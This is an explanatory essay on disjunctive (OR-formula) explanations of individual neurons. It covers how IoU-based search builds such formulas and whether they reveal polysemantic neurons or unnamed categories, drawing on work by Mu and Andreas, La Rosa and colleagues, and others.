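# Disjunctive neuron explanations: unrelated features in one neuron, or one category without a name

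## Neurons, labelled concepts and the question an OR-formula raises

A disjunctive neuron explanation describes one unit of a neural network by a list of labelled concepts joined by OR, such as "water OR river OR blue". Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, obtain such lists by comparing the inputs that activate the unit with the labels people have given those inputs. The same formula can describe a unit that responds to several unrelated things or one that detects a single kind of thing for which the set of labels has no word.

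### Neurons and activations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. A neuron, or unit, is one output of a layer, and its activation is its value for a given input. Roughly, the activation is high when the input fits the pattern the neuron learned in training.

What counts as one output depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies each of its small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of activations over the image, and the whole channel counts as one neuron. A researcher can therefore see where in a photograph the neuron was active and how strongly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which introduced the formulas, examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained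 to sort photographs by scene.

Modern language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector of numbers for each one. People usually look for neurons in the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the standard block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the token's vector h to a greater width, the function σ acts on each entry separately (in the original transformer it sets negative entries to zero), and W₂ returns the result to the original width. The neurons are the entries just after σ, and each has one activation per token.

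Those entries are special because σ acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for directions that the architecture singles out in some such way. Nothing singles out the individual coordinates of the vectors that a transformer passes between blocks, so there is no particular reason to expect any one of them to mean anything.

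### Datasets with labelled concepts

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many inputs through the network and see which ones activate the neuron. Doing this by eye is slow and relies heavily on the researcher's judgement. A probing dataset is a collection of inputs in which the concepts have already been labelled, and these labels replace part of that judgement.

The best-known example for images is Broden, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled from five older collections. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names, which makes colours far more common than anything else in Broden. A colour label has 59,250 sample images on average,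 compared with 38 for a scene label.

The annotation vocabulary is the fixed list of labelled concepts. Mu and Andreas used photographs from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, with a vocabulary of 1,105 concepts made up of scenes, objects, parts of objects, and colours. They also probed a language network, of an older design than the transformer, that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each neuron in this network has one activation per sentence pair. For this network, the vocabulary consisted of the 2,000 most common words in the data, parts of speech, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences.

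The vocabulary is large, with over a thousand concepts, but people chose it for purposes other than explaining neurons. The labels in ADE20K describe what people see in photographs of places. A network that learned to tell those places apart need not rely on the same categories.

### From one label to a formula

Network Dissection, the method that Bau and colleagues introduced along with Broden, describes each neuron with the single label that fits it best. It takes the strongest 0.5 per cent of the neuron's activations across the dataset, marks the image regions where they occur, and compares those regions with the regions that belong to each label. It measures fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the neuron's and the label's regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the best label's IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector for that concept.

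They also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons at all. They took a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and mixed its outputs by a random rotation. A rotation loses no information, so the later layers could undo it and give the same answers. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80 per cent. In that layer, at least, the neurons lined up with human concepts much better than arbitrary directions did. The result may not carry over to large language models, where Elhage and colleagues report that it seems rare for a neuron to correspond to one clean feature.

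The labels were often good but sometimes only near misses. For one neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines", the method returned "crosswalk". Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activated each neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, compared with 91 per cent of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the vocabulary, whose colours and textures could match a good interpretation for only a minority of the neurons. They warn more generally that a neuron will score badly if it matches a concept people understand but Broden lacks.

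A single label can also leave out relevant concepts, because a neuron can pass the threshold for several at once and Network Dissection reports only the top one. The 2017 paper already shows neurons for which a single label is awkward, including one active on horses and dogs and another active on white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues call these generalizations of concepts. "Animal" would fit horses and dogs, but it is less clear what would fit the ellipsoids and jets, beyond a description of their shape and colour.

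Mu and Andreas point out that a neuron may respond reliably to dogs without being a dog detector. So they let the explanation be a formula that combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, and had a program search for the formula whose regions best overlap with the neuron's. For example, Network Dissection labels their unit 106 "bullring". The longer formula joins bullring, pitch, volleyball court, baseball field, tennis court and several more with OR, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

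A formula can describe a concept missing from the vocabulary only by combining terms already on the list. One neuron received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", whose terms seem unrelated. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and judged that the neuron detects vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate. Researchers are still developing the method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the search for the best formula, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) includes results with other probing datasets, one of which has 459 labels. A neuron's formula may change with the probing dataset even though the neuron stays the same.

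### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Many researchers treat features as directions in a layer's activation space. Each direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is a special case.

The term "feature" is hard to define more precisely, and this matters for OR-formulas. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat or car" is one, although it looks like a mixture of two. If only properties that people understand are features, the definition leaves out any that a network may have learned but people have not discovered. They prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. By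 that standard, whether a neuron for cats and cars has one feature or two depends on whether a larger network would separate them.

Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts, and they state that it need not have a natural human description. They use "feature" for the structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Some concepts were named only after researchers found neurons that detect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse patterns on the other. The researchers found these neurons confusing at first, but now call them high-low frequency detectors and think they help the network find the edges of objects, especially against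 a blurred background. So the lack of a ready word for what a neuron detects is weak evidence that it detects several things.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example, also from InceptionV1, is a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate it strongly and found cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of anything cats and cars have in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the idea for language with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

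In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call a neuron polysemantic if it can activate for several disparate classes or concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation aff…ect the network's behaviour with respect to each concept. A formula records only where a neuron is active, so it could at most show polysemanticity in the first, weaker sense.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important ones, but when each was rare, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but the interference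 does little harm as long as few features occur together.

Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, while superposition is a property of a whole layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) connects the two with a pigeonhole argument. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. Barez and colleagues caution, however, that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons in the strict sense, for instance in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words.

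### "Water OR river OR blue"

Suppose that the search returns the hypothetical formula "water OR river OR blue" for some neuron. Mu and Andreas report a neuron with the same three terms, unit 483, but its formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which picks out water that is brown, green or grey. They class it as a specialization, a narrower version of a concept that Broden already has. The hypothetical formula raises a question that the real one does not, which is why "blue" appears as an alternative to "water".

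"Water" and "river" clearly belong together, so any disagreement is about the third term. According to the polysemantic reading, the disjuncts (the concepts that OR joins) include unrelated features. On this reading, the neuron responds both to water and to the colour blue wherever it appears, so a photograph of a blue wall in a dry room should activate it.

According to the category reading, the neuron detects one thing that the vocabulary divides up or leaves out, which might be open water of every sort. Broden has separate labels for "water", "river", "sea", "lake" and "swimming pool", and a formula of limited length can't include them all. If enough of the blue in the dataset is sea and pools, adding "blue" could cover much of what is missing. It would also cover skies, shirts and walls that the neuron does not respond to, but the formula would still be the best available as long as the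 gain in overlap outweighed these false matches. If this reading is right, the blue wall should not activate the neuron.

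## How the search builds an OR-formula, and when it adds unrelated concepts

The search selects labels for a formula, such as "blue", by counting locations, regardless of what the labels mean. It can therefore add an unrelated concept for the same reason it adds a missing member of a category.

### From an activation map to a set of locations

Mu and Andreas start from the neuron's activation map for each image. The map has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, so they enlarge it to the size of the label masks by interpolating between its values. They then apply the same threshold as Network Dissection, counting the 0.5 per cent of locations with the strongest activations as active and the rest as inactive.

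After this step, every neuron has the same number of active locations, whether it responds strongly to one thing or faintly to many. Differences in strength above the threshold no longer matter. The enlarged map is also blurry, so the active region rarely follows the outline of an object. This helps explain why IoU scores stay far below 1 even for neurons that look like good detectors.

For the language network, Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero as active.

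### Scoring formulas and extending them

A label marks a set of locations too, and the connectives combine such sets. "A OR B" covers every location with either label, "A AND B" covers those with both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those that have A but lack B. If N is the set of the neuron's active locations and L the set that the formula covers, the score is

IoU(N, L) = |N ∩ L| / |N ∪ L|,

where the bars stand for the number of locations in a set. The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they share nothing. The counts run over the whole dataset at once, so a concept that fills many images carries more weight than one that appears in a handful.

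Scoring every possible formula this way would take too long. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives, there are about 12 billion three-term formulas, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which keeps only the ten best candidates at each step. The search first scores each label on its own. It then joins each of the best ten to every label in the vocabulary with each connective and scores the results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

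Longer formulas fit better. Across the 512 neurons, the mean IoU rose 68 per cent, from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten terms. Terms beyond the tenth added little. For unit 106, where the method is at its best, the label "bullring" alone has an IoU of 0.05, a three-term formula reaches 0.12, and the full list of sports fields, with its two exclusions, reaches 0.17.

The size of the gain is a poor guide to whether the terms belong together, however. Mu and Andreas list their first forty neurons without selection, and the list contains gains of every kind:

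- Unit 7 rises from 0.057 for "vineyard" to 0.127 for "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field", which is plainly one category.
- Unit 16 rises even more steeply, from 0.031 for "ice skating rink" to 0.112 for a ten-term list that includes several gyms and courts but also a windmill, a hangar and a fire escape. Mu and Andreas judged this neuron polysemantic.
- Unit 29, which they judged to detect house facades, barely moves, from 0.088 to 0.093.

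An OR-formula can hide a single property even when the vocabulary has a label for it. The best single label for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. With three terms, the search returns "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058. Mu and Andreas looked at the images and described the neuron as detecting red things. The search dropped "red" because a list of places that tend to contain red matched the active locations more closely.

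La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that a longer formula can raise IoU artificially, and they recommend reading IoU together with other measures. They compared single labels with three-term formulas in the same layer of ResNet-18. Mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08 with the longer formulas, but the other measures hardly improved. The neuron was active on 18 per cent of the label's area, up from 15 per cent, and the label covered 15 per cent of the neuron's active locations, up from 14 per cent. Among images containing the label, the share in which the neuron was active somewhere within it fell from 58 to 53 per cent. The spread from neuron to neuron was larger than any of these last three changes, so they may not mean much individually. Still, a three-term formula on average leaves 85 per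 cent of the neuron's active locations unexplained.

### When adding a concept with OR pays

The IoU formula determines exactly when another disjunct raises the score. Let A be the number of active locations, I the number of active locations that the formula covers, and E the number of inactive locations that it covers. The union then contains A + E locations, so

IoU = I / (A + E).

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* uses this form of the score, with the name "extras" for the inactive locations.

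Suppose the search now adds a concept with OR, and the concept overlaps none of those already in the formula. It brings in i active and e inactive locations. The active ones were already part of A, so only the inactive ones enlarge the denominator, and the new score is (I + i) / (A + E + e). Multiplying out shows that this is higher than the old score exactly when

i / e > I / (A + E).

Adding the concept raises the IoU if the concept's ratio of active to inactive locations exceeds the current IoU. If the concept overlaps the formula, the same rule holds, but i and e count only the locations that the formula does not cover yet.

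This example shows how low this bar is, using invented numbers and a calculation that none of the papers contains. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active pixels. "Water" covers 4,000 pixels, 300 of them active; "river" covers 500, 100 of them active; and "pool table" covers 600, 50 of them active. The labels do not overlap.

| Formula | Active pixels covered | Inactive pixels covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
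| water | 300 | 3,700 | 300 / 4,700 = 0.064 |
| water OR river | 400 | 4,100 | 400 / 5,100 = 0.078 |
| water OR river OR pool table | 450 | 4,650 | 450 / 5,650 = 0.080 |

"River" has a ratio of 100 to 400, or 0.25, which exceeds the threshold of 0.064. "Pool table" has a ratio of 50 to 550, or 0.091, which exceeds the threshold of 0.078, so it enters the formula even though the neuron is inactive on 92 per cent of the pool-table area.

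The search adds concepts easily because IoU scores are low. At an IoU of 0.078, adding a concept with OR raises the score if the neuron is active on more than about 7 per cent of the concept's area. If the formula already described the neuron well, with an IoU of 0.5, the neuron would have to be active on more than a third of that area. Disjunctions of loosely related concepts are therefore most likely for neurons that the vocabulary describes badly, which at these scores includes most of them.

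The extra term may be more than noise. The neuron is active at only 0.5 per cent of all locations, so in the example it is active on pool tables about seventeen times as often as at an average location. The neuron may respond to a second, unrelated feature, or pool tables may share something with water, such as a flat surface of even colour.

The 92 per cent is also a share of the pool tables' total area, not of their number. The 50 active pixels could cover one table in twelve completely, if the neuron responds to a particular kind of table, or a small patch on every table, if it reliably responds to some part of all of them. La Rosa and colleagues' averages suggest that the difference matters in practice, since the neuron was active on only 18 per cent of the formula's area but in 53 per cent of the images that contained it. Scene labels widen the gap because they cover the whole image,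 so a neuron that responds to one object in the scene will leave most of the label inactive.

The score depends on a concept's size as well as its accuracy, so the search can choose a common concept that mostly doesn't fit over a rare one from the right category. Suppose the vocabulary also had a label "canal" with only five pixels, all of them active. Adding it to "water OR river" would give 405 / 5,100, or 0.0794, slightly less than the 0.0796 from adding "pool table". With one place left in the formula, the search would choose "pool table", even though "canal" fits perfectly and belongs to the same category as "water" and "river".

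The same arithmetic applies to "water OR river OR blue". Suppose 2,000 blue pixels lie outside "water" and "river", and 200 of them are active. Adding "blue" would raise the IoU from 0.078 to 600 / 6,900, or 0.087. The IoU would be the same whether those 200 pixels were all on sea and swimming pools or all on walls and shirts, so we can't use it to decide between the two readings.

Excluding a concept with "AND NOT" raises the score when i / e is less than the current IoU, where i and e are the numbers of active and inactive locations removed from the formula. Unit 106 may therefore still be active on the football fields that its formula excludes. At an IoU close to 0.17, excluding a region can raise the score even if the neuron is active on more than a tenth of it, which is over twenty times its average rate. "Sports fields except football fields" is a good summary of the formula, but it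 may overstate how much less the neuron responds to football fields than to other sports fields.

### Why so many formulas are disjunctions

La Rosa and colleagues note that most formulas returned by beam search join their concepts with OR. This is partly due to the data. AND can only shrink the region a formula covers, and it leaves nothing if the two concepts never occur at the same location. In that case, AND NOT changes nothing, because there is no overlap to remove. Only OR can add locations, and it works for any pair of concepts.

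In Broden, most pairs of concepts never overlap. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* also includes two datasets in which no labels overlap, Cityscapes (street scenes, with 25 concepts) and a version of ADE20K (with 847 concepts). When no labels overlap, any formula that improves on a single label has to consist of labels joined only by OR. Researchers who probed a network only with such a dataset would get a disjunction for every neuron whose formula has more than one label, whatever the neurons had learned.

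Mu and Andreas expected that a neuron in the language network might fire for a group of words with similar meanings, so they added an operator, NEIGHBORS, which means the OR of the five words closest to a given word in a standard set of word vectors. One neuron's formula combines the neighbours of "couch" with "inside", "home", "indoors" and "eating", all in the second sentence of the pair. The operator lets the search add a small category in one step, but only if the word vectors group the words as the network does. Formulas for this network kept improving past thirty terms.

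### Activation ranges and default labels

The threshold of 0.5 per cent is a convention, and later layers may also use weaker activations. La Rosa and colleagues therefore divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values, and searched for a separate three-term formula for each range. They call this Clustered Compositional Explanations. The original search took them over an hour per neuron. They cut this to under two minutes by adding a quick estimate of the IoU, which let the program skip most candidates without changing the result.

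For the weakest activations, the search often returned unions of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", or colours together with something general, such as "Black OR Blue OR Sky". The same few formulas recurred across many neurons. On untrained networks, the search returned formulas of this kind for every range of activations. These formulas are called default labels because the search arrives at them when the activations are random.

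The definition of IoU explains why this happens, at least in an idealized case simpler than anything in the paper. Suppose a neuron is active at random on a fraction p of all locations and a formula covers a fraction c. On average they share a fraction pc, so the IoU is about pc / (p + c − pc). For any fixed p, this increases with c, so when there is no pattern to match, the formula with the highest IoU is the one that covers the most locations. In Broden, a few common colours joined by OR cover more locations than almost anything else.

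Default labels can have high scores. In ResNet-18, the formulas for the lowest range had a mean IoU of 0.27, while those for the highest range, which are the informative ones, had a mean of 0.09. A large random set of locations can score better than a small meaningful one, so an IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how many locations were active.

La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, to see how often each range had a default label. They took ResNet-18's activations after ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but for DenseNet-161 they used activations that could be negative.

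| Activation range | ResNet-18, with ReLU | DenseNet-161, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

In both networks the default labels cluster around zero, where the lowest values lie with ReLU and the middle values lie without it. A few ranges had formulas that mixed default and specific labels, which would be the worrying case for "water OR river OR blue". Mixed formulas were rare in ResNet-18, with none in the highest range, and made up 2 per cent of the highest range in DenseNet-161.

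Default labels account for some disjunctions, but probably not for the ones that Mu and Andreas report, which come from the strongest activations in ResNet-18. A rough calculation supports this. If a neuron is active on 0.5 per cent of locations and its formula has an IoU of 0.078, another disjunct can raise the IoU only if it adds less than about 7 per cent of the dataset. A larger concept would bring in too many inactive locations, even if it covered every active one. Eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent, which is too much. "Blue" could join "water OR river" only if there were not too much blue elsewhere. For other networks and thresholds, a researcher can run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If that produces a similar union of colours, the union is not evidence of either an unnamed category or several features.

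The ranges also show that a formula for the strongest activations can miss part of what a neuron does. In the network with ReLU, weak activations often matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones matched more specific objects. The weak activations tended to surround the object that produced the strong ones. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialization. Their example is unit 455, which matches streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Unit 368 instead matches a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges, so a search restricted to one range could produce a simple formula that misses the others.

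### Formulas that beam search misses

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula before completing it. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced it with a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. For each unfinished formula, their program calculates an IoU ceiling that no extension can exceed and a floor that the best extension is sure to reach. It discards a formula if its ceiling is below the highest floor found so far, and examines the rest in order of their ceilings. Since the ceilings are never too low, the program can't discard the best formula. On Broden, it took about 1.6 hours per neuron for ResNet-18, roughly as long as the original beam search.

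"Best" here means best among formulas of at most three different concepts, built by adding one label at a time. Beam search with a list of five candidates missed the best formula for 9 per cent of the neurons in ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. In most of these cases, the formula it found used different concepts from the best one. In the others, the concepts were the same but the connectives were arranged differently.

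Among the neurons whose formula changed, mean IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. The DenseNet-161 means fall on either side of 0.04, the threshold Bau and colleagues required before calling a neuron a detector. La Rosa and Gilpin doubt that the best formula is worth finding for a neuron below that threshold. The high share of changed formulas in DenseNet-161 may therefore be partly due to neurons that no formula describes well.

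Small differences in score can nevertheless go with large differences in meaning, as these neurons from ResNet-18 show:

| Unit | Formula from beam search | Best formula |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow (0.0435) | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool (0.0466) |
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette (0.0875) | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior (0.1001) |
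| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat (0.0687) | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop (0.0691) |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp (0.0451) | (table OR chair) AND dining room (0.0508) |

Unit 39 looks like a detector for bedding if we use the formula from beam search. With the best formula, it looks polysemantic, or perhaps like a detector for soft or flat rectangular things, a category the vocabulary has no word for. The two formulas differ in IoU by only 0.003, but anyone who judged the neuron's coherence from its formula would reach a different verdict depending on the search.

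The search must have missed the combination of "pillow", "pool table" and "swimming pool" because no pair of these labels was among its five best candidates. Beam search extends every candidate on its list with every label, and OR gives the same result in any order, so any one of the pairs would have led to all three at the next step. A longer list was enough to fix this. Mu and Andreas kept ten candidates in 2020 and had already reported the combination for this neuron.

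For unit 30, a list of ten did not help. Mu and Andreas found the same three places as the later beam search and interpreted the neuron as a porch detector. The best formula keeps the balconies but replaces the other two places with tables in dining rooms. The search adds one label at a time and can't attach a finished pair to "balcony interior", so it could reach this formula only if "table AND dining room" were on its list after two steps. The three-term formula scores higher than Mu and Andreas's longer one, which reached only 0.089. The two studies used slightly different vocabularies, but the comparison suggests that a bad early choice can lower the score more than several extra terms raise it.

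The best formula is sometimes the more coherent one. Unit 56's formula changes from dining tables and lamps to the tables and chairs of a dining room, which reads much more like a single category. Unit 41 is harder to judge. One formula combines butcher's shops, rubble and meat, where only rubble seems out of place. The other combines pink mountains and butcher's shops, which might share a colour and a texture or might be unrelated. Their scores differ by only 0.0004, too little to prefer one description over the other. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that such near-ties may arise when a neuron encodes more than a short formula can express.

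Two formulas can have the same concepts and the same score, yet one can be misleading. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responded to ball pits only outside dining rooms. The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so that claim can't be checked against it. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers exactly the same pixels but applies the exclusion only to flowers, where it can be checked against the images.

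## The two readings and the sorting of neurons by hand

Because the search ignores what labels mean, a person has to judge afterwards whether the concepts in a formula belong together. Researchers have mostly done this by reading the formula and looking at images that activate the neuron. Two teams have published counts from such inspections. One judged 31 per cent of its neurons polysemantic, and the other about 85 per cent.

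### Cutlery, dice and poetry

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, distinguish two kinds of neuron that respond to several things. A faceted neuron responds to different things with a shared meaning. A cutlery neuron, for example, activates for knives, forks and spoons. A polysemantic neuron responds to things without a shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. The inputs that activate either kind fall into several groups, so someone has to judge whether the groups are related to tell which kind a neuron is. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this is "currently a subjective definition" and leave what counts as shared meaning to future work.

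An OR-formula can be read in two ways. On the category reading, a single property explains why the neuron is active on each of the disjuncts, and the neuron also responds to things that have this property but are not in the formula. On the polysemantic reading, there is no such property, and at least two of the disjuncts activate the neuron for different reasons.

In the category reading, the shared property can be a use, an appearance or an implication for the network's task. Knives and forks have the same use, while a cradle and a fire escape have at most a similar appearance. Words with different meanings can also belong together because they are evidence for the same answer. In the language network that Mu and Andreas studied, one neuron's formula joins "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" and "sits", all in the second sentence of the pair. In the training data, second sentences with verbs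 like these often contradict the first, and the neuron pushes the network towards the answer "contradiction".

It is also unclear how broad the property may be. Dice and poetry are both things that people make, so under a broad enough heading even the standard example of a polysemantic neuron would count as faceted. But "things people make" also covers many things that don't activate the neuron. A proposed category therefore has to exclude what leaves the neuron inactive as well as include what activates it. If a neuron responds to knives, forks and spoons but not to plates and glasses, "cutlery" is a better description than "things on a dining table", although both cover knives, forks and spoons.

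Other papers use different definitions. In *SPICE*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues describe polysemanticity as the activation of one neuron by "multiple, often unrelated concepts". "Often" allows for related concepts, so the cutlery neuron might count as polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as an interpretable property that most people would recognize, a restriction that Elhage and colleagues avoid. The shares of polysemantic neurons reported in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

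Counting the patterns a neuron responds to does not show whether they are unrelated features or one category. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model seemed to fire on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. This method would count three patterns for a cutlery neuron but only two for a neuron that responds to dice and poetry.

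The ambiguity arises even with a single label. Suppose a neuron fires on nearly every river in a dataset, but rivers account for only a small share of its firings. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the neuron may be highly polysemantic, or it may represent something more general than the label, such as water.

### The hand sort by Mu and Andreas

Mu and Andreas took a random sample of 128 of their 512 ResNet-18 neurons and inspected each one along with its formula of up to ten terms. They judged that 88 neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 they called polysemantic, by which they meant that the neuron fired for at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the 88 meaningful neurons into three classes:

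| Class | Neurons | Share of the 128 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, related words | 50 | 39% | towers |
| One category, unrelated words | 28 | 22% | vertical rails |
| Specialization (A AND NOT B) | 10 | 8% | water or river, but not blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | 31% | bookcases and fire stations |

The 28 neurons with unrelated words have formulas that look just like those of polysemantic neurons, but Mu and Andreas put them in a different class because of what they saw in the images. Judging by the words alone would add these 28 to the 40 neurons classed as polysemantic, raising the total to 68 of the 128 neurons sampled, or 53 per cent instead of 31 per cent. The paper does not give this higher figure, which is calculated from its counts.

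The 53 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because a few of the 68 neurons may have formulas whose words do go together. Mu and Andreas also published their classifications of the first forty neurons in the layer, and one of these, unit 17, is a clear example. Its formula lists auditoriums, conference centres, cinemas, theatres, cinema screens and courtrooms, nearly all of them places where an audience faces the front. But Mu and Andreas classed the neuron as a category with unrelated words and described what it detects as "flat areas". They seem to have asked whether the words expressed the property they saw in the images, which is stricter than asking whether the words are related to each other.

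Looking at images can also show that a neuron is polysemantic when its formula seems coherent. The three-term formula for unit 9 is "ball pit OR plaything OR kindergarten classroom", which suggests places and things for children's play, but Mu and Andreas called the neuron polysemantic and listed grass, balls and other things. A formula can therefore make a neuron seem more or less coherent than it is, and nobody has published a count of how often each error occurs.

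Since the sample covers only a quarter of the layer, the 31 per cent also has a sampling error, which by the usual formula is about 7 percentage points in either direction, assuming all the verdicts are right. The choice between judging by the words and judging by the images can change the figure by up to 22 points, about three times as much.

### A detector of vertical rails

The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is the paper's main example of a category with unrelated words. ("Autobus" is the dataset's label for a bus.) No everyday category includes these three things and leaves out most others. According to Mu and Andreas, all three have vertical rails, such as the bars of a cradle.

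The explanation is plausible and specific enough to test. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to prison bars and garden fences, but not to a cradle with solid sides. Mu and Andreas don't report testing either prediction.

Part of the first prediction could be tested with existing labels. Broden has no label for vertical rails, but it has "railing" and "fence", which both appear in formulas for other neurons in the same layer. Areas with these labels should often contain vertical rails, yet neither label appears in this neuron's formula. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the published formula has three terms and "railing" may have narrowly missed a place. The labels may also cover many railings with horizontal bars. Measuring the neuron's activity on railings and fences would take little effort, and low activity would cast doubt on the explanation.

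One experiment in the paper comes close to a test. Mu and Andreas pasted a picture of a cradle into a photograph of a street, and for some sizes and positions of the cradle, the network's classification changed to "fire escape". They told the NeurIPS reviewers that this example was less reliable than another, in which they pasted an igloo into a corridor and the network classified the image as "clean room". The cradle result suggests that a cradle makes the network more likely to classify an image as "fire escape", presumably through this neuron.

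However, both readings predict that result. If the neuron detects vertical rails, the cradle's bars activate it. If it is polysemantic, the cradle activates it because cradles are one of the things it responds to. Either way, the activation counts in favour of "fire escape". Telling the readings apart would require pasting in bars without a cradle, or a cradle without bars.

### What the sorting leaves to judgement

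Mu and Andreas say only that they inspected the neurons manually. They do not report how many people sorted the neurons, whether these people worked independently or how often they agreed, and the appendices add examples but no such figures. These questions do not appear in the paper's four published reviews, though one reviewer noted the lack of experiments with end users and another found the part on image classification too short for such a complex question. Bau and colleagues, by comparison, had asked raters to check their labels.

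It is hard to know how reliable the verdicts are without a second opinion, and some of those on the first forty neurons look debatable. Unit 34 has the formula "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel". Mu and Andreas described it as responding to beds and shelves, and called it polysemantic. Yet beds and shelves are both common in such rooms, so another person might have called it a bedroom detector. They described unit 1 similarly, as responding to windows and shelves, but placed it among the categories with related words because its formula consists mainly of shops.

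A different objection applies to unit 21, which Mu and Andreas called polysemantic. Its formula combines bookcases, books, fire stations, garage doors, libraries and video shops. Bookshelves and the panelled doors of a fire station both consist of long horizontal bands, and the unit might respond to those. This is speculation, and the images might rule it out. But Mu and Andreas accepted this kind of property for unit 14, which they described as detecting fences and horizontal lines.

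To call a neuron meaningful, a person has to find one property that fits the images, but they can call it polysemantic just because they found none. A neuron that detects something nobody thought of is therefore labelled polysemantic. This could have happened to the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 before Olah and colleagues worked out what they had in common. The opposite error is to accept a property that is too vague. Mu and Andreas described unit 27, whose three-term formula is "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct", as a detector of "dome-like things", and other neurons as detectors of debris or complex white structures. Such properties are easy to see in a handful of images once someone has suggested them, but only a test on new images can show how often these neurons fail to respond to domes or debris.

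The length of the formulas also affects the result. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as polysemantic if at least some of its concepts were unrelated, so one odd term among ten can be enough. Because the search so easily accepts concepts that fit poorly, a person is more likely to find an unrelated one in a long formula. But a longer formula can also correct a mistaken impression. The three-term formula for unit 36, "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier", suggests a ship detector. The longer one adds a lighthouse, a cannon, a roller coaster and a water tower, which is how the neuron got the description "complex white structures".

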